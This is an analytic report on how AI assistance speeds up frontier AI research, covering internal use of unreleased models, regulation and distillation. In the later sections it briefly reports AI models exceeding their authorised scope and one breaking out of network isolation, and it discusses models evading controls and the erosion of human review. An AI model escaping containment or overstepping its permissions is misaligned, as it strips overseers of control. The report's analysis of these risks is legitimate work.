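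Counting lines of code avoids relying on self-reports, but it can exaggerate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as they had before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality. An assistant can write 400 lines for a task that a careful engineer would have done in 50.

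### Developers outside the laboratories

Studies of ordinary software developers measure the difference between writing code and finishing something with it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It used records of who used which AI tools to compare developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't (a matched event study).

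The main measure of coding activity was the number of commits, the saved changes a developer makes to a project. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised commits by 40 percent. Interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. Alongside that 180 percent increase, developers started only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. App marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

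Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that human work limits the rest of the process, because somebody has to decide what to build, review the code and judge when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. If both initially matter equally, even unlimited AI effort raises output by only 26 percent without more human effort. The equal weights are assumed here for illustration, but the example shows how a large gain in coding can have a small effect on the final product.

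A frontier laboratory may keep more of the speed-up, because much of its code is for internal experiments and doesn't need polish or customers. But its researchers still have to choose and interpret the experiments, and they may have to wait for chips. The study is therefore better evidence that task speed-ups shrink before a product is finished than of how much they shrink at Anthropic or OpenAI.

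METR's best-known experiment found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, a speed-up factor of about 0.84, but believed that it made them faster (Dubach 2026, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*).

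A year later, METR published new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR thought that developers were probably gaining more speed from AI than in the first trial, but it could no longer measure the gain reliably because many did not want to work without AI. If developers hold back the tasks for which they most want AI, the experiment will underestimate how much AI helps.

The 19 percent slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed so much. The gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and their actual speed is still relevant, because Anthropic's twelvefold figure depends on the same kind of belief.

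### What the figures imply for AI progress

Good evidence now supports premise 1, that AI makes researchers at frontier laboratories more productive. It is less clear how much AI speeds up AI progress, because the output figures and METR's progress figure are hard to reconcile.

In the earlier worked example, labour had an exponent of 0.4 and algorithms supplied half of AI progress. Under those assumptions, a twelvefold output speed-up would make AI progress about 1.85 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate. But staff reported a twelvefold gain only in October, and METR's estimate covers the whole year since October 2025. The sixfold gain they reported a few months earlier would make progress 1.5 times as fast, and the fourfold gain before that would give 1.4. If staff exaggerate, as seems likely, the true figures are lower. The 2.2-fold gain that the R&D Automation Index might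 imply would give only 1.2.

The difference may arise because hiring contributed more than METR thinks, or because the benchmark scores overstate the improvement. Labour may also matter more to AI progress than was assumed in the example, in which case further gains in productivity would have larger effects too. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would help to decide between these explanations.

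METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments, so a shortage of compute may not cancel the benefit of faster researchers. METR isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Still, if Anthropic's progress has sped up without faster growth in training compute, extra research labour probably has some effect. Outsiders don't know whether compute for experiments has grown faster than before, which weakens this evidence.

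The table shows what METR's estimates would mean for a capability that is three years away at the old pace. It applies METR's guess that AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration to every estimate, and assumes a constant speed-up.

| METR's analysis | Progress speed-up | Speed-up from AI alone | How much sooner the capability arrives because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.08 | 3 months |
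| Other developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.32 | 9 months |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.72 | 15 months |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.52 | 22 months |

Even the lowest estimate gives an effect nearly as large as the four months in the worked example, in which AI sped up half of an engineer's day tenfold. The main estimate gives almost four times as much. These dates apply to Anthropic, and they would apply to the whole frontier only if no other laboratory reached the same point first. A laboratory with fewer chips or less capable internal models might gain much less from the same kind of assistance.

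## Whether human-led assistance speeds research less than autonomous agents

Suppose a company accepts that its coding assistant speeds up capabilities research. It could instead stop selling AI help to researchers, sell an autonomous research agent, or restrict who may use the assistant and for what. Concern about faster research is a strong objection to the assistant if the alternative is no AI help, but it favours the assistant if the alternative is an agent that would speed up research even more.

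### Compared with no AI help

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that each engineer gets accepted. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

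Some of that increase had other causes. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was 1.46-fold. Two other methods gave smaller and less certain effects. Only about 12 percent of the gain came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up over months of use. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Counting pull requests also measures how much developers do, not how valuable their work is.

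Even so, an assistant very probably speeds up research compared with no AI help, so the worry about faster and more reckless development still applies in full. But no single company can decide that the whole field will go without AI help.

### The Cyborgism proposal

In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous writer janus argue in detail for speeding up alignment research with AI assistants rather than autonomous agents. Their "cyborg" is a person who works with a language model through specialised tools and understands its behaviour well enough to steer it closely.

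Kees and janus's main example is Loom, a writing interface in which the model produces many continuations of a text, arranged as a tree. The user supplies the goals, cutting off the branches that go wrong and extending the promising ones. They preferred models trained only to predict text, because further training tends to make a model more like an agent and narrows what it can produce.

The paper lists three ways the plan could fail. First, it might not speed up alignment research enough to matter, since much of the evidence is anecdotal. Second, it might advance capabilities directly, because the easiest way to make a tool more useful is often to let it pursue goals. The paper compares this to a missile, whose designer can improve its shape and sights only so far before the missile has to steer itself. Third, capabilities researchers might adopt the tools, which is the paper's main concern.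 It suggests that tools might exploit the differences between the two fields, since alignment research was wordier and more philosophical while capabilities research relied on quick trial and error, but it predicts that most tools would help both.

Most assistants sold today offer less protection than Kees and janus intended. Claude Code takes an instruction, carries it out and waits for the next one, which is roughly what they call a genie. They argue that a genie needs the same skills as an agent, so improving one helps build the other. A researcher who directs Claude Code still chooses the goals, but the product is already close to the autonomous agents that Kees and janus wanted to avoid.

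### People as a brake

Human-led research seems slower than autonomous research because a person has to choose the problem, answer the assistant's questions and check the results. If a project has ten steps that each take a person a day, and AI can do any of them almost instantly, handing over the first step shortens the project from ten days to nine. Handing over the ninth shortens it from two days to one, and handing over the tenth removes the last human delay.

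*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that each handover of work to AI speeds up research more than the one before, so a laboratory gives up more and more speed by keeping people in the process. This is another example of Amdahl's law.

According to a figure from Anthropic, Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session would take about a fifth as long. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because a researcher can run several sessions at once and work on one while another waits.

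At the company that He and colleagues studied, code review was the main limit on speed, and the company kept pace by letting more work bypass human reviewers. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89, while AI systems reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19. People commented on only 21 percent, down from 39. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though this measure could miss slower damage.

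Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had roughly halved since early 2024. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects generally, pull requests by people working with AI mostly close without explicit review, and close faster than those by people or AI alone.

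Human checking slows research only if people actually check. A researcher who approves everything she sees barely slows research and does little to make it safer.

### Whether agents can do without people

The ten-step example assumes that AI does every step as well as a person. In mid-2026 this was not true of open-ended research, according to an experiment by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

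The agents did all the engineering. They fixed problems with rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete manuscripts. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses and dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions. It failed in similar ways, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

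The experiment produced only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The experiment also leaves out research that a computer can score. Agents have beaten human experts at some tasks of this kind, such as improving the training of small language models. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of frontier development consists of such work. An agent with poor judgment about research questions could still be very useful to a laboratory that mainly wants higher scores on fixed tests.

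*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared different amounts of human involvement in a system that takes a machine-learning topic from an idea to a finished paper. Working alone on ten topics, the system produced eight valid papers, two of which met the standard for acceptance. With human input at a few important decisions, it again produced eight, and seven met the standard. When a person had to approve every stage, only five of ten met it. Liu and colleagues think that approvals at unimportant stages added noise without information.

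More attempts did not make up for the missing human input. In a separate test, the automatic version tried each of ten topics three times and kept the best paper for each, but only three of the ten papers met the standard. The samples are small, and Liu and colleagues were testing their own system. Still, the results suggest that a laboratory short of chips may get more research done if a person steps in at the right points, because it wastes fewer experiments.

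*Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in an industrial system for research on recommendation software. When a researcher chooses the ideas and reviews the code, and the system does the rest, her hands-on work falls from hours or days per idea to minutes. Skipping her checks saves more of her time but risks using training resources on weaker ideas. Once each idea takes her only minutes, waiting for chips may well delay research more than waiting for her.

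For open-ended research, human-led assistance probably speeds up progress more than the autonomous agents tested in mid-2026 would. This weakens the argument that assistance is slower and therefore safer. The argument is stronger for tasks that a computer can score, where removing the person saves time and reduces quality less.

### How assistance turns into autonomy

Agents may not need human judgment for much longer. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. They also cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

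The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They put the chance at 18 percent if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, higher than their estimate without that condition.

If agents become faster than human-led research, choosing assistants instead would slow research down, unless the assistants help developers build such agents sooner. Kees and janus feared that they would. When a researcher rejects a proposed experiment or picks one of five plans, her software can record what she saw and what she chose. A developer can train a model to predict her choices, then let it make the choices it predicts well.

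Kees and janus thought people would always be tempted to collect data from cyborgs' sessions and use it to automate the human's part, because this saves effort and lets the work grow. Their own long-term plan includes training models on this data, although the purpose of the training is to fit the model more closely to the person using it.

Such records could be valuable training data because they contain examples of researchers doing what the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did badly, such as abandoning a failing approach or deciding which criticism matters most. They would be imperfect, though, because a log may record that a researcher dropped an idea but not why, and it may take months to find out whether she was right.

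Liu and colleagues' system already has a feature, SmartPause, that records how often a person overrules the system at each stage. It pauses for her input less often at stages where she nearly always approves, and more often where she tends to intervene. The system also saves lessons from her feedback for later projects. SmartPause learns only which decisions she is unlikely to change, not how to make them for her, but if she usually approves, she will make fewer decisions over time.

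Assistance can give way to autonomy gradually because there is no sharp line between them. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses a five-level scale, from research without AI to autonomous research, and finds that the most common levels today are those at which people still steer the work or verify the results. A laboratory can move up such a scale by dropping one approval at a time. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has already risen quickly. Pistillo and colleagues think laboratories have handed over decision-making, such as whether to release a model, less than any other part of the work.

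The evidence for pressure to remove people is stronger than the evidence that their records will train their replacements. The company of He and colleagues handed much of its reviewing to AI when people could not keep up. SmartPause is only a small step towards learning a researcher's judgment. Either process weakens the case for assistants. If an assistant keeps research slower this year but helps to produce next year's agents, it may only postpone the acceleration.

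### Compared with restricted access

Restricting access could in principle slow capabilities research while leaving safety researchers their tools. Kees and janus considered keeping research tools within the safety community. Developers could also weaken a model for certain kinds of work. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This also hindered research into the risk, because Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model in their experiment.

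A third form is a mandatory lag before developers may use a new model for AI research, a proposal that Bodkin and colleagues mention. With a lag of six months, researchers could still use older models, but each new model would start to speed up the development of its successors six months later than it otherwise would. The lag would have to cover laboratories' own staff to have this effect, because a limit on the models a company sells does not stop its researchers from using stronger ones internally.

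## Internal use of unreleased models by leading laboratories

Internal use is a laboratory's use of its own unreleased models in its work, whether or not it later releases them. While a model is unreleased, the laboratory has a private lead, because it does research with a model that its rivals, outside safety researchers and regulators do not have.

A lead gained from using an unreleased model doesn't show up in public rankings. If two laboratories' released models are equally good, but one laboratory has had a stronger model writing its training code for months, outsiders will think the race is closer than it is.

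### How an unreleased model helps to build the next one

When a training run finishes, the laboratory tests the model and gives staff access to it, often in a more useful version than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. A company may also let an internal system read its private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. Staff can also run the models on far more chips. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, puts the difference at something like 10,000 times the compute the public uses. So an outside researcher is at a disadvantage even after the laboratory releases the model.

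Staff then use the model to help build its successor. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, take effect within days and often need no retraining. Fine-tuning often takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to Davidson. Improvements to the basic training method have to wait for the next full training run, which can take months however fast the researchers work.

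A laboratory could train a model for one month instead of three, but the run would use only a third of the compute. Davidson thinks this loss is small if AI has already made training 10,000 times more efficient. Today the loss would cancel about a year of progress in algorithms, so long training runs still slow the cycle down.

Laboratories release a model some time after training it, if at all. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists some of the work a company must do first, which includes building filters against misuse, designing the product, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners and dealing with lawyers. The company also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but that don't help AI research, such as making slides. Meanwhile, it may already have trained the next model. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had three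 trained but unreleased models in early November 2026: Model 2, finished in July; Model 3, finished in August or September; and Model 4, finished in September or October.

### How much exclusive use adds to a lead

Suppose two laboratories are level, and both use released models that make AI progress 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. One of them then finishes a stronger model and keeps it to itself for four months. With this model it progresses 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly METR's estimate of the speed-up from AI at Anthropic. (The 1.4 is invented.)

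In four months the first laboratory makes as much progress as it would have made in 6.8 months without AI (4 × 1.7). Its rival makes 5.6 months' worth (4 × 1.4). The difference is 1.2 months, and the rival, working at 1.4 times the old pace, needs about 26 days to make it up. In general, exclusive use for a time T adds

T × (a/b − 1)

to the lead, where a is the progress speed-up with the private model and b is the speed-up with the models the rival has.

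Four months of exclusive use therefore adds less than a month to the laboratory's lead. But if the laboratory always has a better unreleased model, its lead grows by about two and a half months a year. These gains depend heavily on the ratio of the two speed-ups. If the private model tripled the laboratory's rate of progress and the rival's speed-up stayed at 1.4, the lead would grow by more than a month every month. If the rival also had an unreleased model, with a speed-up of 1.6, four months would add only about a week.

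The last case is probably the most realistic for Anthropic and OpenAI. Sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Their lead is larger over developers and university safety teams that have only the public models.

It is hard to tell how much stronger the private models are. 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) reports that Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, which customers can use. Anthropic estimates that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 points a year. At that pace, the 4.1-point gap equals between three and four months of progress. At 1.9 times that pace, METR's estimate for the past year, it equals about two months.

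A two-month gap seems small for models described as "far more powerful". The index may understate the difference because the newest models get nearly full marks on many of its tests, or Mills's sources may have had particular abilities in mind. Mills reports, for instance, that with the help of an unreleased Claude model, one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem left unsolved for over 150 years.

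### Documented cases

Long periods of internal use are not new. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These head starts probably did little to speed up research, because the models of the time were poor research assistants.

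Claude Mythos Preview was a much better model, and Anthropic restricted access to it. Anthropic put it about 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

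If access to Mythos had greatly sped up all of Anthropic's work, the company's next models should have been unusually good. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and was only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. This is only weak evidence against a large and immediate effect, because much of the work on Opus 4.7 may have been finished before staff had Mythos. METR did find faster progress when it included the models Anthropic trained over the summer.

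The first of those was Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The report showed that Model 2 was stronger than Claude Mythos 5, the company's best public model at the time (Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5*, 2026).

OpenAI's cases involve models that were hard to control. In July 2026 it disclosed that it had paused and later restored the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that the company had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept it for further training. The July case shows that a laboratory can interrupt internal use when it is worried enough. Shelving a release costs the company sales but doesn't by itself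 stop researchers from using the model.

OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. The company published its account on 18 November, according to *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk.

### Speed in a few hands, out of sight

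Stix and colleagues argue that internal use will concentrate AI progress in very few companies. AI researchers are a laboratory's scarcest and most valuable staff. Once models can do much of their work, the company with the best model gains the most, and uses the gain to train a better one. Selling access then becomes less attractive, because the revenue is small compared with the value of the research and rivals can use the model too. They therefore expect some models to be used only inside the company that made them.

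This argument is only moderately strong at today's speed-ups, since the leader in the example above gained less than a month from four months of exclusive use. It would be much stronger if the best private models sped up research two or three times as much as any commercially available model.

Patel gives a reason to expect the gap in ability between internal and released models to widen. If models improve twice as fast, a four-month delay before release doubles the gap. He also thinks the delay will grow, because releasing a model slows down research and each release may provoke a backlash from workers who fear for their jobs.

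The laboratories were still releasing strong models in late 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But by the end of November Anthropic had paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). According to Mills, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

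Stix and colleagues expected companies to withhold models mainly for competitive advantage. Anthropic says its reason is safety, but withholding a model gives a company the same private lead whatever the reason.

Whether keeping a dangerous model internal is reckless depends on the danger. If the worry is that a customer will use the model to design a weapon, allowing only employees to use it removes most of the risk. This restriction helps much less if the model may evade its controls, since employees give it access to code, chips and the training of its successor. Patel argues that a company whose monitoring is too weak for public release should not trust the same model with AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's September incident supports Patel's argument, because that model broke through its isolation inside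 the company.

Outsiders are also slow to learn what is happening. When a company releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors look for faults, and the company often fixes the ones they find. Kwon and Casper point out that nothing similar happens with internal systems. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says policymakers have trouble judging how fast AI research is going because most of it happens inside frontier laboratories.

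Besides its work at Anthropic, the outside evaluator METR has tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read the models' recorded reasoning, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed. Participation was also voluntary, so developers with something to hide are the least likely to be reviewed this way.

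### Whether a lead lets a careful leader slow down

A laboratory that is six months ahead can spend two months on safety and still be first, but a two-week lead is too short for that. On this view, a private lead is useful if a careful developer has it, and a rule that shrank the lead might leave that developer less time for caution. How a lead affects laboratories' willingness to take risks is a separate question, and the answer may differ between the leader and those behind it.

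Secrecy may also help slow the race, because competitors cannot copy or build on a model they have never seen. Stix and colleagues suggest that withholding models could selectively "cool" it.

Anthropic presents itself as a leading laboratory that is willing to slow down. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

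Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In the worked example, gaining six weeks would take about six and a half months of exclusive use. But the delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its researchers can keep improving the training method while they wait.

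A company that delays a model's release can still use the model to speed up its own research. When Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, it gave up revenue and part of its public lead, but any researcher who had the model during those months had a tool that competitors lacked. A company slows its capabilities research only if it postpones training or limits what its own staff do with new models, as Anthropic now does for the first 14 days.

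It is also hard to check whether a leading lab has slowed down. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is ready. But the blog also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the filing for its share offering, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Even an honest delay by a leading lab might not make up for the race that gave it the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages others to race when it races towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that it could set the same example from second place.

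The reply therefore works only under three fairly demanding conditions: the leader has to be careful, use its lead to slow development and not just to delay releases, and be far enough ahead to do so. Anthropic has met the second condition at least once. But internal use gives the same advantage to any laboratory that is ahead, whether or not it is careful.

### What the law requires

AI laws mostly concern products, so their duties tend to begin when a company releases one. The main exceptions are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, together with the EU code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. The table follows Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis.

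| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal use | Explicit | Explicit, but limited to New York | Probable, if a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Routine duties | Quarterly summaries of internal use and a yearly review of the company's safety framework | The same | A safety and security framework, with a detailed report on each model only when the company puts it on the market |
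| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required throughout a model's life, for serious incidents |
| Main gap | No definition of "extensive" internal use | The same | The company judges which changes in capability call for a new assessment |

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Kwon and Casper wrote before New York finalised the Act, so some details may have changed.

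Neither of the two American laws defines when internal use becomes "extensive", and this matters because internal use grows gradually. A laboratory might give a new model to ten researchers in the first week, to a hundred in the second and to everyone a month later. The first ten may be the ones designing the next model, and then most of the research benefit comes before the number of users looks large.

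The EU's AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow. A model that writes training code for a commercial product also serves a commercial purpose, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it, though a company could argue otherwise.

All three regimes depend heavily on what companies choose to tell the authorities. California and New York require confidential summaries of risk but not the test results behind them, and have no independent way to verify the summaries. New York requires developers to register, but the register doesn't list the models they use internally. California has no register, but protects some employees who report problems.

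These duties could still reveal a serious danger that a company would otherwise keep to itself, but they do much less about its private lead. The summaries are confidential, so rivals and outside safety researchers learn nothing from them. They also cover risk, not how much faster the company's research is going. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months, so a regulator could get a quarterly report on one model after staff have started using its successor.

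Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies write a system card before they start using a powerful model internally, and share it with selected staff and government agencies. They also proposed a dedicated board inside each company to oversee internal use. According to La Nación, Amodei calls in his November essay for laws that require a risk assessment for training and internal use as well as for release, and that let government agencies or authorised third parties block models whose risk is unacceptable. Kwon and Casper found that the government could enforce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, only once a company released a system to outsiders.

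## Small laboratories and hobbyists reproducing frontier techniques

Smaller companies, university groups and hobbyists try to catch up with frontier laboratories by reproducing or adapting techniques that those laboratories have already shown to work. If AI assistance helps these followers a lot, dangerous capabilities will reach more developers, some of whom will be reckless.

### Four barriers

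To reproduce a frontier technique, a small laboratory or hobbyist has to know that it works, know how it works, do the engineering and pay for the compute. An AI assistant helps with some of these much more than others.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, a company that tried to build one might have spent months on an idea that failed. The release removed much of that risk. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because one success persuades other laboratories to put effort into the same goal. An AI assistant adds little to this effect, since other laboratories only need to hear about the success.

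Learning how to reproduce frontier techniques is hard because companies keep the details secret. Small laboratories and hobbyists piece them together from papers, gossip and people who change employers. An AI assistant can explain what is public and guess at the rest, but someone has to test the guesses, which requires chips.

An assistant helps most with the third barrier, engineering. It can write the training code, prepare the data and find out why a run crashed. It helps much less with compute, which the follower still has to buy or rent.

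Past reproductions suggest that a lack of compute is often what delays followers longest. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model, R1, four months after o1-preview. One likely reason is that matching GPT-4 took an enormous training run, while followers could add reasoning to models they already had. Epoch AI also describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months using limited public information.

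University groups built reasoning models too. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released s1-32B, which scored 59.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, released less than five months earlier, scored 60 percent, according to Epoch AI. People did all this work when AI assistants were weak or absent, so followers can reproduce frontier techniques quickly without them.

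### Whether agents can do the reproducing

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents reproduce machine-learning research. Agents had to replicate 20 leading conference papers from scratch, including the code and the experiments. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent. On a subset of the papers, people with doctorates or doctoral training in machine learning did better.

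The other benchmark distinguishes knowing a technique from being able to implement it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as fast as possible. In each of 19 tasks, an agent got the training code behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some agents also got hints, which ranged from an outline of the code to a description like one in a paper. The agents struggled even with detailed hints, so in mid-2025 knowing a technique wasn't enough for them to implement it reliably.

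These scores are more than a year old and almost certainly understate what agents can do now. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 agents had done all the engineering for two research projects in the experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, though the agents' judgment about the research was poor. Reproducing a technique takes less of that judgment than inventing one, because somebody else has already found a direction that works.

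Hobbyist projects show a similar change. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot. He said he had written nearly all of it by hand because coding agents were no help. In January 2026, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he reported that nanochat could train a model slightly better than GPT-2 in about three hours, for $73, on eight rented H100s, a common data-centre chip. He estimated that OpenAI had spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips became cheaper and faster. A week later the training time was down to 2.76 hours, according to the *nanochat* leaderboard.

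In March Karpathy had an agent improve training code. His program, autoresearch, gives the agent one file of code, one score to improve and a fixed time for each attempt. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour on a single chip, according to *autoresearch*. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. At nanochat's rate of about $3 per chip-hour, two days on one chip cost around $145, plus the agent's fees.

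Critics told Karpathy that companies had automated this kind of search for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. But only about 3 percent of the experiments led to an improvement, and the code was 630 lines long, orders of magnitude shorter than the code for training a frontier model. An enthusiast with an agent can now do experiments that used to take a skilled engineer weeks, but the resulting model is still about as good as one from 2019.

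### Learning from a rival's model

A small laboratory or hobbyist can get by with less compute by training on a stronger model's answers, a method often called distillation. A single subscription to the stronger model may provide both a coding assistant and training data.

Distilling a frontier model into a smaller one can cost far less than training the original. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and says that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of its output are enough to distil it into a smaller model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, training R1 costs about $8 million. Distilling it into a free model with 32 billion parameters costs about $1,600, not counting the price of R1's answers.

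A distilled model is weaker than the original. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, while its 32-billion-parameter copy scored 62.1 percent and its smallest copy, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error, which takes more compute and engineering.

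Analysts disagree about how much distillation helps companies near the frontier. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. But when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argued that distillation had contributed little, if anything, and that Moonshot had applied known methods well.

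If Interconnects is right, preventing distillation wouldn't stop a competent follower. It would matter more to small developers, who cannot afford to train a strong model without it.

### How far followers trail

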